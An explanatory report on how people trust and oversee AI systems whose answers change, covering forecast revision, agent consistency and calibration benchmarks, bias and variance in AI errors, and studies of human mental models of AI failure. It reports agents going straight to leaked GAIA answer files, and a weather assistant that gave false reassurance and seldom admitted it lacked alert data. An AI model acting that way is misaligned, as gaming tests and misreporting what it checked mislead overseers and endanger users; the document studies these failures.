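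Probabilities seem to help only if they are calibrated. In the first experiment of 2020, half the participants also saw probabilities from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time whatever probability was shown. Those probabilities had no significant effect on trust.

### Two forecasters at once

People often see different forecasts from different sources on the same day. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn gave 349 students the same school-closure task with two forecasters side by side. Before they saw the outcome, students trusted a forecaster a little less when the other disagreed than when the two agreed (2.95 against 3.11), and were less confident in their own decisions (2.93 against 3.27).

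Once students knew how much snow had fallen, disagreement between the two forecasters had no significant overall effect on trust, while accuracy had a very large one. Trust was 3.51 for a forecaster who was right and 2.40 for one who was wrong. Students lost slightly less trust in a wrong forecaster if the other had disagreed, perhaps because the disagreement had prepared them for an error.

Participants' estimates stayed close to the average of the two forecasts, leaning slightly towards the higher one, and they closed schools more often when the forecasts differed (63% against 57%). An overseer who puts the same question to two AI systems might similarly treat disagreement as a reason to check.

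### Why honest probabilities have to change

Suppose that on Monday the chance of heavy snow on Wednesday is 30%. New data on Tuesday will either raise it to 60%, which has a one in three chance of happening, or lower it to 15%, which has a two in three chance. The average of the possible Tuesday forecasts is

⅓ × 60% + ⅔ × 15% = 20% + 10% = 30%,

which is Monday's forecast. This has to be true of any forecaster who uses all her information. If she expected Tuesday's probability to be higher on average, she would already have a reason to raise Monday's. In general,

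today's probability = the expected value of tomorrow's probability.

She can therefore be certain on Monday that she will revise the forecast, without knowing whether it will go up or down.

Over 300 such weeks, heavy snow falls in 90. Tuesday's forecast is 60% in 100 of those weeks, and snow follows in 60 of them. It is 15% in the other 200, and snow follows in 30. Both days' forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but Tuesday's are much more useful. Under the points system in the experiments, closing is worthwhile when the chance of heavy snow is above one in three. Someone who relied on Monday's 30% would keep every school open and lose 6 points for each of the 90 snowfalls, a total of 540. Someone who used Tuesday's forecasts would lose 200 points by closing 100 schools and another 180 on the 30 snowfalls that followed a 15% forecast, a total of 380.

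The Brier score improves too, from 0.21 for Monday's forecasts to 0.165 for Tuesday's. The improvement of 0.045 equals the average squared revision (⅓ × 0.30² + ⅔ × 0.15²), so a forecaster who doesn't publish her revisions misses out on that improvement.

Honest revisions can still look bad. In this example the forecast falls two times out of three, and it doesn't snow in 70% of the weeks. Anyone who gives early warning of an unlikely disaster will usually have to back down, as the forecasters did in Washington State. Revising the forecast only part of the way towards what the evidence supports would make the changes look smoother, but also make them predictable. If she raised the forecast to 45% when the evidence supported 60%, a regular user could learn to expect another rise.

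### When nothing new has happened

An AI can also change its answer without new information. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of heavy snow, but an AI says 20% on half its runs and 40% on the other half. Its average forecast is correct, but the random variation worsens its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the average squared size of that variation (0.1²). Honest revisions improve the expected score by their own average squared size.

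An overseer who sees 20% become 40% can't tell from the numbers alone which kind of change it was, but a developer with records of many forecasts can look for signs of each. Suppose an honest forecaster starts at probability *p*. If each change in the forecast is squared, including the last one to the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), the squares add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. In the snow example the average total is 0.21, with 0.045 from Tuesday's change and 0.165 from the change when the outcome is known. A much higher average over many forecasts suggests random variation or overreaction, and a much lower one suggests that the forecaster is holding revisions back.

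When a forecast changes because new data have arrived, the overseer should generally replace the old answer with the new one. If the AI has simply run again, the second answer is no better than the first, and averaging them makes more sense. The students in both snow tasks did roughly this, mostly replacing Monday's forecast with Tuesday's and averaging the simultaneous ones. But an AI's second answer also comes after its first, so someone who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a different reply may take it for an update, although the question contained no evidence.

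### From snow to AI

Visible errors reduced trust in every one of these experiments, so that finding is the most likely to carry over to AI. People will probably also accept a change more readily if they can see what caused it, but none of the experiments tested this. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest studying whether it matters if a change comes from unsettled weather or from a forecaster's lack of skill.

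The students' tolerance of revisions is less likely to carry over to people overseeing an AI. Most people know from experience that forecasts improve as the day approaches, but they have no such reason to think that an AI's latest answer is its best. The students also learned the outcome every time. An overseer may never find out whether a legal summary was right, in which case a changed answer could be her main evidence of the AI's reliability. These studies also measured trust and closure decisions, but participants had no option to check a forecast.

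A direct test could give overseers realistic work, such as approving expense claims. An AI would make two recommendations on each claim, one after the other. The second would be the same as the first, different because a missing receipt had arrived, or different for no reason. Each of these three groups would include both right and wrong second recommendations, and the researchers would match changes and errors for how much they affected the decision. For right and wrong recommendations separately, they would record whether people accepted, checked or overrode the second one. Telling only some participants why the recommendation had changed would show whether an explanation helps.

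To detect a difference as small as the one in the third snow experiment between forecasts that were revised and right and those that were unchanged and wrong, the study would need roughly 800 people seeing both kinds. It should also run for weeks and include an AI that never revises its forecasts and is wrong more often as a result, because the snow experiments left out this drawback of consistency.

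## How consistent and predictable are current AI systems?

A developer can measure an AI's consistency by giving it the same task many times and counting how often the result changes. Researchers have started doing this with AI agents, systems that work through a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. One successful run shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it would succeed again. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, therefore recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds in all of several runs of the same task.

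### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. The steady agent always solves the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 10. The variable agent has a 90% chance of solving each task on every run.

If both agents attempt every task eight times, the steady agent solves 90% of tasks on all eight attempts, while the variable agent solves only 43% (0.9⁸) that consistently. But the variable agent solves almost every task at least once, so a developer who counted the best of eight attempts would rank it higher.

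Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

The score for each task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average across tasks.

| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
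| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Success on all eight runs | 90% | 43% |
| Success on at least one of eight runs | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score records only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question counts as perfectly consistent. The score also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but its score over five runs averages 0.2, because it sometimes succeeds or fails four or five times by chance.

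### Scoring an agent's confidence

The other two measures need the agent to state how confident it is. Expected calibration error compares that confidence with the results. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, Rabanser and colleagues sort the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|,

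where N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group *b*. They subtract the result from 1, so a higher calibration score is better.

Suppose an agent gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group is right 80% of the time, which is 0.1 below its stated confidence, and the second is right 60% of the time, which matches. The first group makes up 0.6 of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the score is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

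The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which forecasters also use, measures discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. The agent in this example scores only 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. If an overseer accepted only its more confident answers, the accuracy of the accepted answers would rise from 72% to 80%, but the overseer would still have 40 answers to check.

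### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent deals with airline customers, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known faults.

Their protocol called for five runs of each task. To measure sensitivity to wording, they had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, then divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. To measure confidence, they asked each agent to rate its confidence of success from 0 to 100 after it finished. More sophisticated methods are less practical for ordinary customers. Having a second model judge the work adds cost and delay, training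 a separate predictor requires labelled examples, and other methods need access to the model's internal probabilities or calculations, which customers don't usually have.

They concluded that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while consistency and discrimination had improved little. The table gives GAIA scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page, starting with an early model, followed by three pairs of older and newer models. None of these figures describes AI later than May 2026, and companies have since released more capable models.

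| Model and release date | Accuracy | Consistency | Rephrasing | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
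| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many answers right as GPT-5.2, but its consistency hardly changed. A consistency score of 0.60 means that if someone runs the same question twice, there is about a one in four chance that one run succeeds and the other fails.

Discrimination fell in all three pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 79% of questions, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended web tasks contain difficulties that models struggle to anticipate. Another possibility is that developers remove the most obvious errors first, leaving those that are harder for the model to notice.

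Choosing between the two Gemini models means trading accuracy against predictability, and here accuracy is clearly worth more. Under Li and Steyvers' formula, a person who is right 55% of the time without help could reach about 61% with Gemini 2.5 Flash by making ideal use of its confidence. They could reach 79% with Gemini 3.5 Flash by accepting every answer. Even if errors were so harmful that an overseer had to check every answer, she would have fewer errors to correct with the newer model.

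Claude Opus 4.7 was less well calibrated than its predecessor because it was underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found it was the only model that consistently underestimated its accuracy on GAIA. Underconfidence worsens the calibration score as much as overconfidence does, but it leads an overseer who believes the AI to waste time on unnecessary checks rather than let errors through.

All the newer models were less sensitive to rephrasing. Rabanser and colleagues found it odd that many models cope well with technical faults, such as a tool that times out, but do worse when someone rewords the request. But their measure compares only total accuracy. If rephrasing made an agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, the agent would still score 1.0, even though an overseer who had learned which tasks it failed would be wrong about ten tasks.

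### Has consistency really stalled?

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same consistency score on GAIA, 0.84, but Claude 3 Haiku is right 13% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash is right 79% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku is consistent mainly because it repeatedly fails the same questions.

Trends in consistency are hard to interpret. As a model improves from very poor to very good, its consistency score tends to fall and then rise, because it goes from always failing tasks to sometimes solving them to always solving them. Two generations of a model could therefore have similar consistency scores even though an overseer can depend on one much more than the other.

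On the airline test, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.795, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. These figures seem to come from three runs of each task rather than the planned five, because 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs of 26 tasks), but no number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) rounds to it. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the improvement in consistency amounts to one task, although the number of tasks solved on every run rose from 12 or 13 to 18 or 19.

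An overseer would probably care much more about the second change. The comparison supports reporting success on all runs alongside the consistency score, because a model that fails reliably can still get a high consistency score. With only 26 tasks, though, neither change is measured precisely.

On the same test, GPT-5.5 also had better calibration than GPT-5.2 (0.89 against 0.73) and better discrimination (0.72 against 0.57). Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. They suggest that success is easier to predict in a structured task with a limited set of actions, and that a simulated customer's replies may give the agent clues about whether it has succeeded.

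Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Their computing use also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, so someone who can predict whether an agent will succeed may not be able to predict how much it will cost.

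Rabanser and colleagues note that their two tests cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each test with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the results might be quite different with another.

The project's older consistency scores need particular care because the formula behind them was wrong. *New Paper*, an announcement of the preprint, gave scores of 30% to 75%. Under the old formula, an agent that succeeded on four runs out of five scored 0 on that task, instead of the 0.36 it gets under the corrected one. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the team also closed several routes to the GAIA answers, including a file in a folder the agents could open and copies on the web, which many agents went straight to. The corrected consistency scores, averaged over the two tests, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

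### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same input often produces different outputs, though in theory it should always produce the same one.

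One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and the same thing happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers together first and then adds the result to 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

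The order of calculations can vary between runs because servers process users' requests in groups, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. The chips may also schedule parts of a calculation differently each time. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the answer. An agent may then open a different web page and reach a different conclusion.

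Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and point out that this may overestimate reliability in practice, because some agents are more accurate at a higher temperature. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, don't let users choose the temperature. The team ran these models on their default settings, so some of the variation in their results may come from random sampling. GAIA agents also use live websites, which can change between runs.

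A developer could remove the rounding differences by making the computer add numbers in a fixed order. The agent would then score higher for consistency on repeated identical runs, but a trivial change of wording could still change a finely balanced decision. An overseer rarely sees exactly the same request twice, so she should want to know how an agent handles slightly different requests as well as identical ones.

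### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide an AI's errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average:

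error = bias² + variance.

The simplest case is a test that an agent passes with probability *p*. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the correct result is 1 and the average result is *p*. The squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Their sum is 1 − *p*, which is the failure rate.

For the variable agent, which passes each task with probability 0.9, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of its error. The steady agent has the same total error of 0.10, but all of that error is bias because the agent fails the same ten tasks every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

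They used this squared-error method for programming tasks, recording which automatic tests each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Two other ways of dividing the error gave similar results.

A high share of error due to variance is not a sign of a bad model, because the share can rise while the model gets better. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.10 and 0.15. The larger model has less variance and less total error (0.25 instead of 0.60), but variance makes up 60% of its error instead of a third, because the bias has fallen faster. In the pass-or-fail case, the share on any one task is *p*, so an agent that improves from passing 30% of the time to passing 60% doubles its "incoherence".

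### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025 that newer ones have replaced. They used science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In all these areas, variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions.

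Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why variance makes up more of the error when reasoning is longer. To separate the effects of difficulty and reasoning length, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Variance still made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although their accuracy was about the same.

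This does not show that longer reasoning causes random errors, because a model may reason for longer when it has already started to go wrong. When the researchers gave models larger reasoning budgets, which control how much they are meant to think, accuracy improved and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The effect on that share was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts, and in the opposite direction.

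Unusually long reasoning therefore seems to be a symptom of random error, so an overseer shouldn't try to prevent the error by making the AI think less. Length is also a poor guide to which answers to check, since the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell with model size. On the hardest questions, where bias fell faster than variance, that share tended to rise, although the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Bias again fell faster than variance as model size increased.

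Hägele and colleagues take these results as evidence that advanced AI's failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. But most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they accept that bias could be the main source of error where developers have trained an AI towards a badly chosen objective.

Averaging a model's answers reduces random error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. For the larger model in the example above, averaging five answers would reduce the variance from 0.15 to 0.03 and the total error from 0.25 to 0.13. This works only if nobody acts on the individual answers, so it cannot help once an agent has cancelled a customer's flight.

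### Asking an AI about severe weather

An AI's errors also depend on the data and instructions its developers give it. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested this with an assistant that tells people how to prepare for dangerous weather. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, and the main tests took place on 23 October 2026.

Fadurudeen recorded real alerts from the US National Weather Service and built 117 cases from the records. An official alert was active in 69 cases, there was no alert in 32, and the other 16 were for places outside the United States. The assistant received the same cases with and without the alert data, and with different prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model).

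A response counted as false reassurance if it told the user there was no alert, hazard or threat while an alert was active, and as a false alarm if it gave any danger level above "none" when there was no alert.

| Prompt | Alert data | False reassurance | Any false alarm | False alarm rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product's own | Yes | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Neutral | Yes | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
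| Neutral | No | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Neutral, with an instruction to admit it can't see alerts | No | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Without alert data, the assistant gave false reassurance in 38% of cases with an active alert. It never said outright that there was no alert, but it often described conditions as calm. With the data, it gave no false reassurance under either prompt. An overseer who knows whether the alert feed is working can therefore predict this failure much better than one who knows only the assistant's average accuracy.

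She could not rely on the assistant to tell her that the feed was missing. Even when instructed to admit this, the assistant did so in only 12 of 69 responses and gave false reassurance in 31. Without the instruction, it gave false reassurance in 26 responses, and the difference could be due to chance. Fadurudeen recommends that such systems distinguish between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked".

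The assistant still raised false alarms when it had alert data. Under the neutral prompt, it reported some danger in 28 of the 32 quiet cases, a false alarm rate of 87.5%, although it rated nearly all of these as minor. The product's own prompt included an instruction to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that instruction to the neutral prompt reduced the false alarms from 28 to 10. Removing it from the product's prompt raised them only from zero to one, so other parts of that prompt must also have helped.

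If one sentence can change an AI's errors this much, what an overseer knows about those errors can suddenly become outdated. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects.

The test was a small pilot with one model and no alerts of the highest severity. Fadurudeen built the assistant and was the only person to judge its responses for false reassurance. In the first round of judging, 9.1% of responses from the full product contained false reassurance, but the judged rate fell to zero after Fadurudeen wrote more detailed categories. That change makes the zero less convincing, but it can't easily explain the large gap between the versions with and without alert data. An automatic text search would have been worse than a single human judge, because it found only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance. Its results also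 made it look as if the instruction to admit the missing data had solved most of the problem, when it hadn't.

Run-to-run variation affected this assistant too. Four requests to the full product failed because the response lacked required information, and three of those came from places with active alerts. When Fadurudeen reran the failing cases with the same settings, they succeeded, but used 439 to 488 of the 500 tokens allowed. Most likely, small differences in wording had pushed the original responses over the limit. A user in Phoenix or Los Angeles would have received no guidance from the failed request.

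## Do people rely on AI more appropriately when its errors follow a pattern?

Researchers use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. An overseer can't see this boundary, so she uses experience to build a mental model of when the AI is likely to fail. The first expense assistant's overseer has an accurate mental model because she has noticed that the assistant gets foreign-currency claims wrong.

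An overseer's mental model of an AI's errors can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose an assistant makes errors on travel claims in foreign currencies. An overseer who stops trusting it on all travel claims has too broad a model, and wastes time checking domestic claims that were right. Her model is too narrow if she has only noticed the errors on claims in euros, because she will then accept wrong answers on claims in yen. A model that is too broad may last longer, because an overseer who does the work herself without looking at the AI's answer never learns that it was right, whereas accepting a wrong answer often causes trouble that someone notices.

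### The assembly-line game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people learn an AI's error boundary in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. Players inspected objects on an assembly line, such as a small red circle or a large blue square, and labelled each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label. The player could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer.

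Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. By the cost-loss rule, accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

The researchers simulated Marvin and chose the pattern of its errors. They also decided at random which objects were defective, so nobody could get better at the inspection itself. People could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

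On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played. One worker's Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it only on small red circles. This model was too narrow, so she kept losing money on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. A model that was too broad, such as overriding Marvin on all small objects, would have cost her 4 cents on every small square.

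Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores also generally fell when each object had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. But scores rose when a single combination had an extra condition, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

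The researchers then made the errors partly random. The table shows the average payoff for accepting Marvin's answer inside and outside the pattern in each of the four versions.

| Error rate inside the pattern | Error rate outside it | Payoff inside | Payoff outside | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
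| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

People could learn a pattern with exceptions as long as Marvin never failed outside it. When Marvin also made errors outside the pattern, they hardly improved. But they also had less to gain from learning the pattern in that version, because Marvin was right only 85% of the time outside it, just above the 80% at which accepting broke even. Some workers may have been able to work out the pattern but had too little incentive to do so.

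The last version probably most resembles real AI, which seldom works perfectly outside the conditions where people expect it to fail. Workers in the other versions may also have learned less than it appears. To remove spam, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which could have included people who tried to learn the pattern and failed.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that a negligible loss of accuracy can often be worthwhile if it makes an AI's errors easier for people to learn. Their game supports the point about learning, but they didn't use it to test how much accuracy to give up.

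### When an update moves the errors

An overseer's mental model of an AI can become wrong because the AI has improved. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a 95% accurate AI on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and keeps accepting its advice.

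The researchers tested such updates in the assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and halfway through Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group the update was incompatible, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right.

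Workers did better with the compatible update than with no update. They did worse with the incompatible update than with no update, even though it made Marvin more accurate, because they had to learn a new error boundary.

The payoffs help explain the size of the problem. Before the update, a worker who knew the pattern perfectly would earn 3.2 cents a round on average (80% × 4). In the worst case, all the errors after the update fall outside the old pattern. If she keeps using her old rule for 100 rounds, she computes 20 times and accepts 80 times, of which Marvin is right 65 times and wrong 15 times. She earns

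65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents,

or 0.2 cents a round. If she learns the new pattern perfectly, she earns 3.4 cents a round, which is only 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each round she plays with the old rule loses her 3 cents compared with no update, so she needs 15 rounds with the new rule to make up for it. After a compatible update, she could keep the old rule and still earn 3.2 cents.

The harm from an incompatible update is therefore temporary only if the AI then stays the same long enough for an overseer to learn its new errors. GPT-5.5 came out only four months after GPT-5.2, which doesn't leave much time for that.

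Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility in real prediction models, using data on reoffending, credit and hospital deaths. They trained each model on 200 examples and again on 5,000, then calculated the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also got right. The new versions were better at telling the two outcomes apart in every case, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. An ordinary update may change the errors less, because the first versions here were trained on only 200 examples.

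Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. The researchers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could reduce performance noticeably.

### From one answer to another

Marvin's errors depended on a few visible features. But a general-purpose AI can attempt almost anything, so people have to guess from its answer to one question how it will do on a very different one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make this guess the human generalisation function.

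In one example, two AI systems can both answer every arithmetic question. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second is at least as good on every question, but someone who sees it do advanced calculus may give it all their maths questions and end up with a higher share of wrong answers than they would with the first.

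To study these guesses, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its answer to another question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions made no difference to people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were more likely to. They then trained a small language model to predict when an answer would change someone's estimate. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

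The researchers used this model to estimate what people would expect of eight AI systems, and compared the estimates with how the systems performed. If people think an AI has a probability *b* of answering correctly, its answer scores *b* if it is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong. They divided the total score by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. An α of 1 represents a person who uses the AI whenever they are at least 50% sure it will answer correctly, and an α of 99 represents one who needs to be 99% sure.

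| | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when errors mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so these models may do worse on the tasks people choose to give them when mistakes matter a lot. For instance, people who saw Llama-2 correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could say which of two actions was clearly wrong, but it failed to do so.

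The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it sounds. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca in the last column is only 0.013, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes most of the benefit of making fewer errors. The scores in the last column depend almost entirely on the questions each AI got wrong, and they imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%.

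The number of wrong answers also matters to an overseer. An AI that gets 20 questions in 100 wrong is still much safer than one that gets 60 wrong, even if people are slightly more confident in each of the 20 errors. The study gives good reason to doubt that better models have more predictable errors, but it doesn't show that an overseer would be better off with Alpaca.

### Carrying beliefs between tasks

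Each person in that study saw only one answer before changing their estimate. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people's beliefs over 30 answers. Participants used what appeared to be the same AI for ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

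Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But participants didn't know that, and it is reasonable to expect an AI that does one task well to be somewhat better at others. That expectation was wrong for this AI, so someone who had just seen it get nine out of ten picture questions right would have started the grammar task too confident.

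People also learned slowly within each task. The researchers compared each change of belief with Bayes' rule, which says how much a new observation should change a probability:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*).

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the new one. *n* is the weight of the person's starting belief, measured as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 50% and a weight of four. One right answer should raise their belief by (1 − 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 0.1, to 60%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, so this person would reach about 55%.

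The researchers had calculated each starting weight by asking participants how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Participants therefore revised their estimates about half as much as their own predictions implied. Such slow revision would make an incompatible update more harmful, because the overseer would follow her old rule for longer.

### Errors where people don't expect them

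AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, which researchers call a jagged frontier. An overseer who expects an AI to fail where a person would may look for its errors in the wrong places.

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people could predict an AI and a human. First, 119 students played a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on the moon. They then watched the first half to three quarters of each of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed. The AI and the human had the same success rate, but the human tried to steady the craft over the landing pad, while the AI tended to come down outside it and slide across the ground.

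The students predicted about 67% of the human's landings correctly and about 58% of the AI's. They would have got 60% right by guessing "success" every time, so by this measure watching the AI fly didn't help them. They thought they had done equally well on both. Students who were better at the game were no better at predicting landings, but they were more confident that they could predict them. If the same is true of professionals, being good at a task won't be enough to make someone good at overseeing an AI that does it differently.

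Kandul and colleagues gave the students no feedback on their guesses, so the experiment shows how people predict an unfamiliar AI, but not whether they could learn to predict it better.

Surprising errors don't seem to discourage people from using an AI much more than expected ones do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either all among the simplest or all among the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

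People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who had seen them on hard diagrams 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis found a clear difference between the easy and hard diagrams only among people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, and only after five errors.

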